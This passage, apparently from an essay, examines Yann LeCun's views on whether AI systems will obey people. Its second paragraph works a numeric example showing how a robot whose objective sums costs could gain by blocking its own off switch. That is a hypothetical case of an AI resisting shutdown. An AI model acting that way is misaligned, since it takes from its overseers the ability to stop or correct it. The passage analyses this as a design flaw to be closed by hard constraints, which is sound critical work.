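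The 2026 post is hard to reconcile with LeCun's earlier design. A machine that can only fulfil the goals people give it has no obvious room for hunger or curiosity, which would influence a robot whatever its user asked for. LeCun could answer that the designer's drives count as goals people have given it, but that leaves open what happens when a drive conflicts with an instruction to shut down. In his conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he said that people will still be the boss of AI systems that solve individual problems better than they do. He was talking about who decides what a research assistant works on, and a machine can accept its work from people and still have a reason to avoid being switched off.

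The equation in the 2022 paper doesn't guarantee obedience either, because it adds all the costs together. If the guardrail against blocking the off switch adds 5 to the total and staying on subtracts 10, the robot does better by blocking the switch. To build a machine that must obey, as LeCun now wants, a designer would have to take the guardrail out of the sum and make it a constraint that no drive can outweigh.
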